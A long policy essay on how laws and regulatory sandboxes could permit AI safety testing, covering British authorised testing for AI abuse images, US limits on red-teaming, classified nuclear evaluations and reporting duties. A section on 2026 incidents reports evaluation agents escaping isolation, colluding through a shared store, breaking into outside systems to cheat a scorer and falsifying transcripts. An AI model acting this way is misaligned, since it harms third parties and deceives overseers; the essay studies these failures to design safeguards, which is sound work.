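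The last restriction needs care, because a rival may have to train its model to refuse the dangerous prompts. It could train on artificial conversations that contain the prompts but no user's words. This also avoids a problem with deletion, because a company can erase its copy of a conversation but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. Users cannot check whether a company has kept to these limits, so a regulator would need access to its training records.

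## Tests that would otherwise be against the law

A safety test may break the law even if it uses no personal data. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated images of children who do not exist. A company that tests its own image model's safeguards by requesting such an image commits an offence if the model produces one. Researchers face related problems when they test another company's model without permission, or when the correct answer to a test question is a state secret.

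### Authorised testing for abuse images in Britain

Most companies have had to test indirectly, according to the UK AI Security Institute's statement *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. For example, a company can check separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws sexual images of adults. If the model does both, the company cannot confirm that the safeguards stop it from combining them.

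On November 12, 2025, the UK government proposed letting approved organisations test whether AI models can generate child abuse images. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities as possible testers, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, already contained a narrower power to authorise tests of software built to make abuse images. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in a letter that the amendment replaced this power with one that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

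The announcement's headline figure was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted reports, and each report is a webpage that may hold many images. The foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 a year earlier, but the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The number in the most severe category still rose from 2,621 to 3,086, which is a better argument for testing than the rise in reports.

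The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act* (2026) let ministers create a defence by regulation and then authorise particular organisations to use it, rather than protecting testers directly.

| | What the Act settles | What it leaves to ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test | Anyone a Secretary of State authorises | The choice of testers |
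| What they may do | Test whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether anyone could use it that way | The limits of each test |
| Conditions | Ministers may set and change conditions, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation | The conditions themselves |
| Breaches | The regulations may create new offences, with a fine as the maximum penalty | Whether to create them |
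| Cost | Testers may have to pay fees that cover the government's costs | The amount |
| Parliament's role | Both Houses must approve the regulations | Individual authorisations, which need no vote |

The Technology Secretary and the Home Secretary will choose the testers. AISI expects them to authorise only a few organisations. It is working with the Home Office and outside experts on conditions that should prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect researchers' wellbeing. In the House of Lords, a minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records.

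The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains why the Act leaves so much out. The government expects both the technology and the list of testers to change, and wants to approve new testers promptly so that testing does not lapse.

Ministers' power to make regulations took effect on June 29, 2026, but they do not appear to have used it yet. If they have not, testers still have no defence to rely on.

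Testers will soon also need the defence because the Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool built to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence had not taken effect by late August 2026. When it does, the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such tools to study them, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Other organisations could argue that they had the tool to prevent crime, which is also a defence. But they would have to prove this in court after being charged, whereas an authorisation would settle the question before the test.

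### What the British defence leaves out

The defence can cover only the offences listed in the Act. The list includes possessing written advice on abusing children, so authorised testers could examine chatbots as well as image models. But it leaves out the offence, in force since June 29, of making or supplying a tool that generates intimate images. A researcher who removed a model's safeguards to see how easily it becomes a tool for undressing people in photographs might commit that offence, and would then have to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool without the consent of the people shown. Ministers can add offences to the list if both Houses agree.

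The list also leaves out the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's counterpart to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). An authorised tester could download a model and examine it on its own computers, but would need permission to attack one on another company's servers. Members of the Lords proposed a defence for legitimate security work in the same bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *CMA Amendments to Crime and Policing Bill withdrawn at Committee Stage* notes that they withdrew their amendments after a debate, as is usual at that stage. Lord Holmes argued in *Amendment 360* that people who protect computer systems deserve legal support as well as respect.

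Child safety campaigners have a different complaint, that the Act allows testing but does not require it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The objection is a good one, because a developer that suspects a fault can avoid finding it by not applying. Even compulsory tests would not prevent all misuse. AISI acknowledges that offenders will keep misusing models after release, especially those they can run on their own computers, where the developer cannot intervene.

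### American law has no equivalent

US federal law also prohibits making and possessing child sexual abuse material, with no exception for testing AI models. It has a narrow defence for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. A company that planned a test of several hundred prompts would not be protected by this defence, which covers people who come across an image by accident.

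In 2025, OpenAI requested immunity for such tests that is close to the British design, but the White House cannot grant it on its own because the prohibition is a statute. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would not help either, since it covers only regulations and guidance.

The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidance on removing known abuse images from training data, and would give developers who follow it limited protection from liability. Removing these images is worthwhile, but a model can still generate new ones by combining things it learned from lawful pictures. Only a test of the finished model would reveal whether it can do this, and the bill does not authorise such tests.

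### Probing another company's model

The lab with the dangerous prompts got them to work on its rivals' models, probably without asking. In the United States, the main protection for such work is a policy that the Justice Department adopted in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It tells federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which has to meet three conditions:

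- The researcher accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The researcher works in a way designed to avoid harm to people.
- The researcher uses the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer.

The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner. It also tells prosecutors not to charge someone merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

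It is unclear how much AI research counts as looking for a "security flaw". Finding a prompt that disables a model's safeguards probably qualifies. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group has a serious fault, but few people would call it a security flaw.

Researchers tried to close this gap by seeking a copyright exemption, which the Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024. The exemption would have let them study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported it. But the Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' main obstacles were terms of service and suspended accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 could not remove. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

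Shayne Longpre and colleagues had already addressed those obstacles in March 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because software that detects misuse can't distinguish a researcher who tries hundreds of dangerous prompts from a criminal. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

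### What has changed since 2024

The EU has come closest to adopting the proposal. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, it asks companies to give independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. For example, evaluators must not misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

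American progress has been mostly voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find prompts that defeat their safeguards against biological weapons, but the companies choose who takes part and which faults count. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such reward programmes, published a standard promise for AI developers to adopt. Developers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on the most capable models, require developers to report serious incidents but do not protect outsiders who test their models.

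None of this helps the lab with the prompts much. Because it is a competitor, it does not count as an independent evaluator under the EU code, and many companies' terms restrict what competitors may do with their models' answers. It would have to rely on the Justice Department's policy and its rivals' goodwill. Its rivals may well show that goodwill, because a company has little reason to sue a lab that has just sent it a useful warning.

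### Nuclear secrets and controlled technology

Some tests require information that the tester is not legally allowed to have. To test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons until the government declassifies it. The government has long read the Act as covering even data that a private person works out independently. In 1979 it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had no access to classified documents. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the courts never settled the point. An AI lab whose model produced an accurate weapon design might therefore hold restricted data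 even if its staff had never seen a government file.

No technology or privacy regulator can waive these restrictions, because they come from a statute that other agencies administer. The Energy Department can clear individuals to see the data or declassify some of it, but it cannot exempt a lab from the Act to make a test more convenient.

The practical solution has been to have people who know the secrets test the model. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, which Anthropic published in August 2025, describes an example. Experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tested Anthropic's Claude models and then gave the company a list of warning signs that it could lawfully have. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separated harmful from harmless conversations about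 nuclear technology with 96% accuracy in early tests.

This arrangement kept the secrets inside the government but made the results hard to verify. Anthropic could not examine the classified reasons behind the warning signs, and independent researchers could examine even less. A university that doubted the 96% figure would need its own cleared staff and the government's cooperation to check it.

Export-controlled information is easier to share because a licence can name the people who may receive it, such as the evaluator's British biologist. But the department that controls the information must give permission, so a place in another regulator's sandbox would not be enough.

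### Would authorisation protect careless or malicious testers?

Someone who wants abuse images could pose as a safety researcher, and an honest researcher could leak them. Even competent organisations make mistakes, and in 2026 some of their tests reached outside systems. Because of these risks, the UK government is considering a new offence for authorised testers who seriously breach their safety conditions.

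The British scheme guards against impostors by choosing testers in advance, while the US Justice Department's policy lets anyone begin and leaves prosecutors to judge their good faith later. Choosing in advance is better for tests involving abuse images or weapons information, where one leaked file can do lasting harm. It would be excessive for most other chatbot testing, because a single test rarely hurts anyone and many of the best findings come from people a minister would be unlikely to authorise.

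Limiting where testers work and what they keep can reduce the harm from carelessness. A tester could run the model on computers with no internet connection, have software score each image and then delete it, and keep only the prompts and the number of failures. This would also spare staff from looking at most of the images. But the safety protocol that AISI published with the child safety organisation Thorn lists reliable detection of abuse images as an unsolved problem, so someone would still have to check a sample. Deletion is less useful for weapons information, because a biologist who has read a working method would still know it after the text was deleted.

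The regulations could preserve the defence for minor breaches of the conditions and withdraw it from anyone who copies the material, passes it on or uses it for another purpose. Removing the defence for any breach could expose an honest researcher to prison over a paperwork mistake, while keeping it after every breach might leave a dishonest tester who copies images facing only a fine.

A short list of approved testers would also exclude most academics, who are often more willing than companies to publish unwelcome results. Ministers could authorise one or two secure facilities to host visiting researchers. The researchers would use the computers there and take away their findings but none of the images.

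## The conditions that replace a waived rule

Relaxing a rule does not remove the danger it was meant to prevent, so regulators usually attach conditions, as British ministers can when they authorise tests for abuse images. A substitute guardrail is a condition that replaces a relaxed rule and guards against the same harm. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act and the schemes in Utah, Texas and the EU use many of the same guardrails, but lawmakers designed these schemes for companies with customers.

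### What each condition guards against

All three American schemes require a risk plan, which makes a company think about what could go wrong before it starts. In Utah, the plan must also cover monitoring, which matters because some risks appear only once people use a system.

A written agreement lets regulators enforce the plan. Without one, a company could describe careful precautions in its application and then drop them. Cruz's bill protects a company from fines and prosecution only while the company keeps to its agreement.

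Limits on scale reduce the harm a mistake can cause. The Utah Legislature (2024) requires every agreement to limit how the company may use its system, for instance by capping the number of users or restricting where the test takes place. Cruz's bill lets companies test "on a limited basis" but sets no maximum.

Disclosure protects people from becoming test subjects without knowing it. Under Cruz's bill, before a company offers a product to consumers, it must state on a public website that the product is being tested, may not work as intended and may expose consumers to the risks that the agency listed. It must also say that it remains liable for any loss the product causes, and tell people where to complain. The EU goes further, requiring informed consent for most real-world tests.

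Record-keeping makes it harder for a company to hide a failure and easier for others to find the cause. Cruz's bill requires participants to keep every record directly related to their participation and to let OSTP, the White House science office, inspect these records on request. It does not give the agency that granted the waiver the same right.

Prompt notice of an incident gives regulators a chance to act before the same fault hurts someone else. The bill requires notice within 72 hours of the incident. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) sets no such deadline and relies on quarterly reports.

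A right to suspend lets a regulator stop a test that has become dangerous. Cruz's bill is weak here because OSTP must give a company that breaks its agreement 30 days to correct the breach before revoking the waiver, and may add more 30-day periods. The company loses its protection from penalties as soon as it breaks the agreement, though, so an agency could fine it in the meantime. In Texas, officials can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk to public safety, and the law sets no waiting period.

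Remaining legally liable gives a company a reason to be careful even if no regulator is watching. No waiver under the bill could remove a consumer's existing right to sue for actual damages or another remedy, such as an injunction. A company could also still be prosecuted for any crime that its waiver does not expressly name.

| Condition | SANDBOX Act (not passed) | Utah | Texas | EU sandboxes |
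|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk plan | Part of the application | Must cover monitoring as well | Part of the application | Part of the sandbox plan |
| Written agreement | With OSTP and the agency | With the AI policy office and the agencies concerned | The law requires approval but mentions no agreement | The sandbox plan |
| Limits on scale | No fixed limit on users | Set in each agreement | No fixed limit on users | Set in the plan |
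| Disclosure to those affected | Public notice to consumers | Depends on the agreement | None specified | Informed consent for most real-world tests |
| Records | Open to OSTP on request | Depends on the agreement | Quarterly reports only | Logs and a full description for projects that reuse personal data |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours | Agreements may set reporting duties | None specified | Required for serious incidents in real-world tests |
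| Suspension | Revocation after at least 30 days to correct a breach | Agreements may allow time to correct a breach before penalties | Removal, with no set waiting period | Authorities may suspend a test, and must do so for serious and irreparable risks |
| Liability | Consumers keep their claims | Under the 2024 act, agreements could cover restitution to users | The law blocks action by the state and does not mention private claims | Participants remain liable for damage to others |

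### The 2026 evaluations that reached outside systems

Two sets of events in 2026 show how these conditions might work for research. Neither company involved had a waiver, but both were doing safety research, because they were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems before deciding what safeguards the models needed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes hacking exercises that the company ran in July on several models, including an unreleased one. The models worked as AI agents, which take actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, agents left each other messages in a shared software store, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took login details and a limited amount of private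 data. They also got into an application run by another company's customer, and later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could cheat it. The exercise's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents an impossible task.

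Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. A team there saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had also not applied its usual monitoring to these exercises. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it improved that system with hindsight.

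OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.

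Hugging Face, the three organisations and the owners of those 15 systems bore the risk of these tests without agreeing to it. Nobody could have asked them, because nobody expected the tests to reach them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion.

### How the product conditions would have worked

The disclosure duty in Cruz's bill would not have applied, because neither company was offering the systems under test to consumers. Even if it had applied, it would have helped little, because Hugging Face had no reason to look for a notice about OpenAI's internal exercises.

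The duty to report incidents would probably have failed too. The bill requires reports of incidents that harm a consumer's health or safety, cause economic damage, or involve an unfair or deceptive trade practice. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, they had not yet done any of this, so the company would not have had to tell anyone. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not count, because the bill defines a risk of economic damage as likely "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. Stealing login details does not physically damage the servers, and Hugging Face is not obviously a consumer.

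The 72-hour deadline is flawed because it runs from the incident, so a lab can miss it before knowing there is anything to report. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April and it found them on July 24, so it would have missed the deadline by about three months. The GDPR also allows 72 hours for reporting a data breach, but counts them from when the company becomes aware of it. That would be fairer for research, but it would reward a lab for not looking, so the lab should also have to review its test records regularly. It should have to tell the victims too, because an organisation can't use its right to sue if it doesn't know it was attacked.

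The 30-day period for correcting a breach is much too long for this kind of experiment. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Anthropic voluntarily stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble, but a regulator who wanted to revoke a less careful lab's waiver would have had to wait for the correction period to end.

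Records can also be unreliable if the system under test can change them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. An inspector who read those transcripts without checking them would have seen commands that the agents never ran. A research waiver should require the lab to keep its logs on a system the model cannot reach.

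### What a research version would need

The first condition is a check that the experiment cannot escape. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the evaluations would have helped it find its problem sooner. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of models continually try to escape. A waiver could require a similar check before the first run and after every significant change. Repeating the check after changes matters because OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet the same day the company finished rebuilding the software store they had abused.

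Labs would also have to report near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. For a waiver, a near miss could be any occasion when a model under test reaches a network, system or person outside the agreed plan, whether or not it does harm. A lab might hide near misses if it could lose the waiver by reporting them, so the regulator could promise not to penalise a lab for any near miss that it reports promptly and corrects.

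When a test becomes dangerous, the lab should stop it before debating the cause. Under a rule OpenAI has adopted for its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could keep the bill's 30 days for correcting a fault but bar the lab from continuing the test while it makes the correction. The agreement would need to define which events trigger a pause, such as an unexpected connection to the internet.

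#### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that independent evaluators work inside labs with access similar to an employee's. They would check that the lab follows its safety procedures and would report incidents as they happen. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that he compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators without waiting for other companies.

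The comparison leaves out the legal powers that bank supervisors have and these evaluators would not. METR's investigation shows why this matters. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about the report. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report mentions.

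METR deserves credit for publishing these limits, but a regulator should not rely on an evaluator working under such limits. A waiver could guarantee the evaluator's access for as long as the waiver lasts and require it to send its findings to the regulator directly. The lab could still ask for changes to the public version to keep out trade secrets or dangerous details.

#### Safety cases

A more demanding condition is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most capable AI models and argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

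OpenAI took up the idea after the July incident in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a long-term aim and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable.

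A safety case for the July exercises would have depended on the claim that agents could not reach the internet or each other. OpenAI already had evidence from late May that this was false. Someone responsible for checking the safety case against new evidence, with the power to withdraw approval, might have stopped the exercises. A safety case that the lab filed and forgot would have made no difference. For a research waiver, the duty to update a safety case may therefore be more valuable than the duty to write one.

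### Would heavy conditions bring back the delay?

A lab might reasonably object that these conditions would take as long to meet as the rule they replace. A university group might forgo a waiver if getting one meant writing a safety case, building a secure facility and hosting an evaluator. OpenAI's experience supports the objection. OpenAI says that its new requirements slow its releases, and that the work after July caused significant cost and delay to its research. Many of its projects remained paused while staff moved them to more secure systems.

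Much of that cost came from repairing weak security across a whole company, so a single research waiver would probably cost less. OpenAI also moved safety research to the new systems first. A regulator could similarly consider safety projects before commercial ones.

The better answer is to scale the conditions to the risk. Utah already does this in a general way, by requiring companies to limit the scale, scope and duration of a test according to a risk assessment, as FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation eligibility requirements* shows. OpenAI reserves its strictest security for its Astra models, which may be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks, and for other cyber-related work. A regulator could publish levels such as these in advance:

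| Research | Conditions | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a public chatbot gives worse advice to some groups, using invented users | A short notice to the regulator and a record of the method | At once |
| Sending dangerous prompts to other labs and evaluators | Approved recipients, secure transfer, a log of everyone who reads the prompts, and immediate notice of a leak | The same day, if the regulator has already approved the recipients and procedure |
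| Running agents that can attack computers, without their usual safeguards | A containment check, live monitoring, an independent evaluator, a safety case and immediate suspension | Only after the regulator approves the facility and method |

Deciding which level a project belongs to is harder. One approach could be to use the model's capability. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

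Perplexity has known problems as a common measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that labs would struggle to compare their figures, and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

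For research waivers, the setting of an experiment matters at least as much as the model's ability. Anthropic's models broke into real systems with basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, so a less capable model might have managed it too. A very capable model that only answers written questions on an isolated computer could do less damage than a weaker one with access to real systems. A regulator should first ask what the model could reach if the precautions failed, then decide how strong the precautions must be based on the model's ability.

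The lab with the dangerous prompts would fall into the middle level. To send a file to a few vetted people, it needs to know who will read the file and how they will store it, but it does not need a safety case.

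## Reports to the legislature, measured results and the end of a waiver

After a test, legislators may have to decide whether to keep, rewrite or repeal the relaxed rule, so they need to know how the test went. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would have OSTP report regularly to Congress on how often agencies waive or change each rule. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025), the reports are meant to inform later policy.

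### What Congress would learn under the SANDBOX Act

Each company with a waiver would report to OSTP 40 days after the waiver starts, 30 days after its midpoint and 30 days before it expires. For a two-year waiver, the reports would fall on about days 40, 395 and 700. In the almost one year between the first two reports, OSTP would hear only of incidents serious enough to require the 72-hour notice.

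The reports cover the number of consumers involved, known and unforeseen risks, harmful incidents and the benefits of the waiver. The last report is due on the same day as the company's renewal request, so OSTP would have recent information when it decides. The agency that wrote the waived rule would not have this information, because companies send the reports only to OSTP.

OSTP would report to Congress every year on the applications received and approved, the companies with waivers, the rules waived and how often, the number of consumers affected, and the benefits and harms to the public.

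The first of these reports could be empty, because it is due within a year of the bill becoming law and OSTP has the same year to set up the programme. If OSTP opened the programme on the last day, a company using the standard route might wait another 149 days for its waiver. Congress could fix this by making the first report due within a year of the first waiver.

### The fast-track vote

OSTP would also send Congress a "special message" each year, on the first day after May 1 when both Houses are in session. It would recommend rules for Congress to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. Any member could then introduce a joint resolution that carried out some or all of the recommendations, and it would move quickly:

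1. A committee has 10 legislative days (roughly, days on which the chamber meets) to consider the resolution. After that, it leaves the committee automatically.
2. The House debates it for two hours and votes, with no chance to amend it.
3. In the Senate, opponents cannot use debate to stop the chamber from taking it up.
4. Congress has to finish within 60 legislative days of receiving the message.

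The Senate procedure seems to have a gap, because the bill sets no time limit for debating the resolution itself. Opponents could still filibuster it, and supporters would need 60 votes to end debate. The Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a similar fast track for rejecting new regulations, limits Senate debate to 10 hours.

The instructions for the special message also lean towards repeal. One paragraph lets OSTP's director list rules for repeal "for any reason", even if no one has tested what happens without them. Another, read literally, requires the director to explain why every rule that an agency waived or refused to waive should be amended or repealed, even if the rule works well. That requirement may be a drafting mistake, since the same part of the text refers to a section 5107(b) that the bill does not contain.

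OSTP could therefore request a waiver, overrule the agency that refused it, judge the results and recommend repeal, all before anyone outside OSTP had to check the evidence.

Congress would have no matching way to end a harmful waiver and would have to pass an ordinary law. Only the director can revoke a waiver, and only because the company has broken its agreement. If a company kept to every term and its test still hurt people, the director would have no ground under the bill to revoke the waiver, but could refuse to renew it if circumstances had materially changed.

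The obvious fix is to let Congress use the same fast track for a resolution ending a named waiver. Such a resolution would be slow in an emergency, and the president could veto it, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. The agency that enforces the rule should therefore also have the power to suspend a waiver if there is evidence of serious harm.

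### Reporting duties in Utah, Texas and the EU

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the state's AI policy office to report to a legislative committee before November 30 each year and to audit companies regularly during their agreements. A 2026 amendment also requires the office to report the agreements it has signed, and allows a second 12-month extension.

In Texas, companies in the sandbox report every quarter on their system's performance, its risks and user feedback. The annual report under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) covers only the number of participants, the overall performance and impact of their systems, and recommended changes to the law.

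Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to report each year to the Commission's AI Office and to the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It does not require them to report to parliaments, but they must publish the reports or summaries of them.

| | SANDBOX Act (not passed) | Utah | Texas | EU sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on each participant | Three over a two-year waiver | Monthly | Quarterly | An exit report, written by the authority |
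| Who receives the yearly report | Congress | A legislative committee | The legislature | The AI Office and the European AI Board |
| What it must include about harm | Any harm to the public | Findings and outcomes | Overall performance and impact | Incidents and lessons learned |
| Refused applications | Numbers, with reasons in the special message | Not required | Not required | Not expressly required |

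Cruz's bill asks for the most detail on paper. Utah's monthly reports and audits would probably reveal a problem sooner.

### What legislators could learn from Utah's reports

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) is a set of slides for the legislative committee. It names one agreement, with the mental-health chatbot company ElizaChat, but doesn't give the number of users, incidents or refused applications. It also says that about 5% of Utah therapists had reported a client harmed by AI, which points to a real problem but doesn't show how many clients were affected.

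The slides were more useful as a plan for legislation. They proposed limits on what mental-health chatbots may do with personal data, and a safe harbor for developers who follow clinical best practice and submit to outside audits. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page, the office's research helped inform a 2025 law that did both in some form. But the office opened only in May 2024, so the ElizaChat test was at most a few months old. Legislators relied on surveys and consultation and had little evidence from the sandbox.

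About three months into Utah's test of Doctronic's AI system, which renews prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. It also disclosed that the office and the company had agreed to change the data the company supplied, with the main safety measures first and economic and health outcomes later. That order is reasonable, but legislators should know when a regulator changes its measures partway through a test.

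Results for the first five months followed in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

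The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because the second review covered only cases that the first doctor had not approved, so it could only raise the approval rate. A fairer check would also have sent a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor, to find any that the first had approved too easily. The actual sample was also small, and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own. The state has started an independent review.

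Doctors also thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them. The office welcomed that caution in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April it asked the state to suspend the test. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that such tests let the state gather data and report its findings to the legislature. They do, but a yearly report comes too late for the board, which could have pointed out risks before the first patient used the system.

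The office later set up a working group with the board and tightened the agreement. Doctors must now first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, rather than 250 in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that two drugs are no longer on the approved list. These changes may be the most useful results so far, because they show where the first version was too loose.

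In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Utah law doesn't require the office to tell legislators how many proposals it refuses or why.

### Funding raised by firms in the UK financial sandbox

Reports like Utah's describe what participants did but cannot show what would have happened without the sandbox. That is harder to estimate because regulators don't choose participants at random. Britain's FCA, for example, picked innovative firms that were ready to test, and investors might have preferred such firms anyway. A difference that comes from who got in is called a selection effect, and it could be mistaken for a result of the sandbox.

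Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, tried to separate the two. They collected data on the money that British financial technology firms raised from early 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups, starting in November 2016, and this allowed two comparisons:

- **Earlier and later entrants.** The researchers compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter in a later group. All of them passed the FCA's selection at some point, so this removes much of the difference in quality.
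- **Entrants and outsiders.** They also matched entrants with firms that never took part but were similar in age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive.

Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any money increased by 50%. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version, also found higher survival rates and more patenting.

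This is good evidence that the sandbox helped firms raise money. Selection could still explain part of the result, because a firm may apply just when it is ready to grow, and matching cannot account for qualities missing from the data, such as a founder's ambition. But funding had not been rising faster among the entrants before they joined, which makes selection a less likely explanation.

The effect on funding is poor evidence about safety. It was strongest in the first six months and no longer statistically significant after a year. The researchers concluded that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality, and that the FCA's help also reduced regulatory costs and uncertainty. Much of the money therefore arrived before a test could have shown whether a product was safe, and a dangerous product could have attracted investors in the same way. The researchers also said it was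 too early to measure effects on consumers or financial stability.

A regulator could use the first comparison for AI safety research. It could admit labs and evaluators in groups, measure how quickly each group shared dangerous findings before and after joining, and compare the results with the record of those still waiting. Because there are only a few frontier labs, one unusual case could change the result, so the regulator would have to publish the individual cases alongside the averages.

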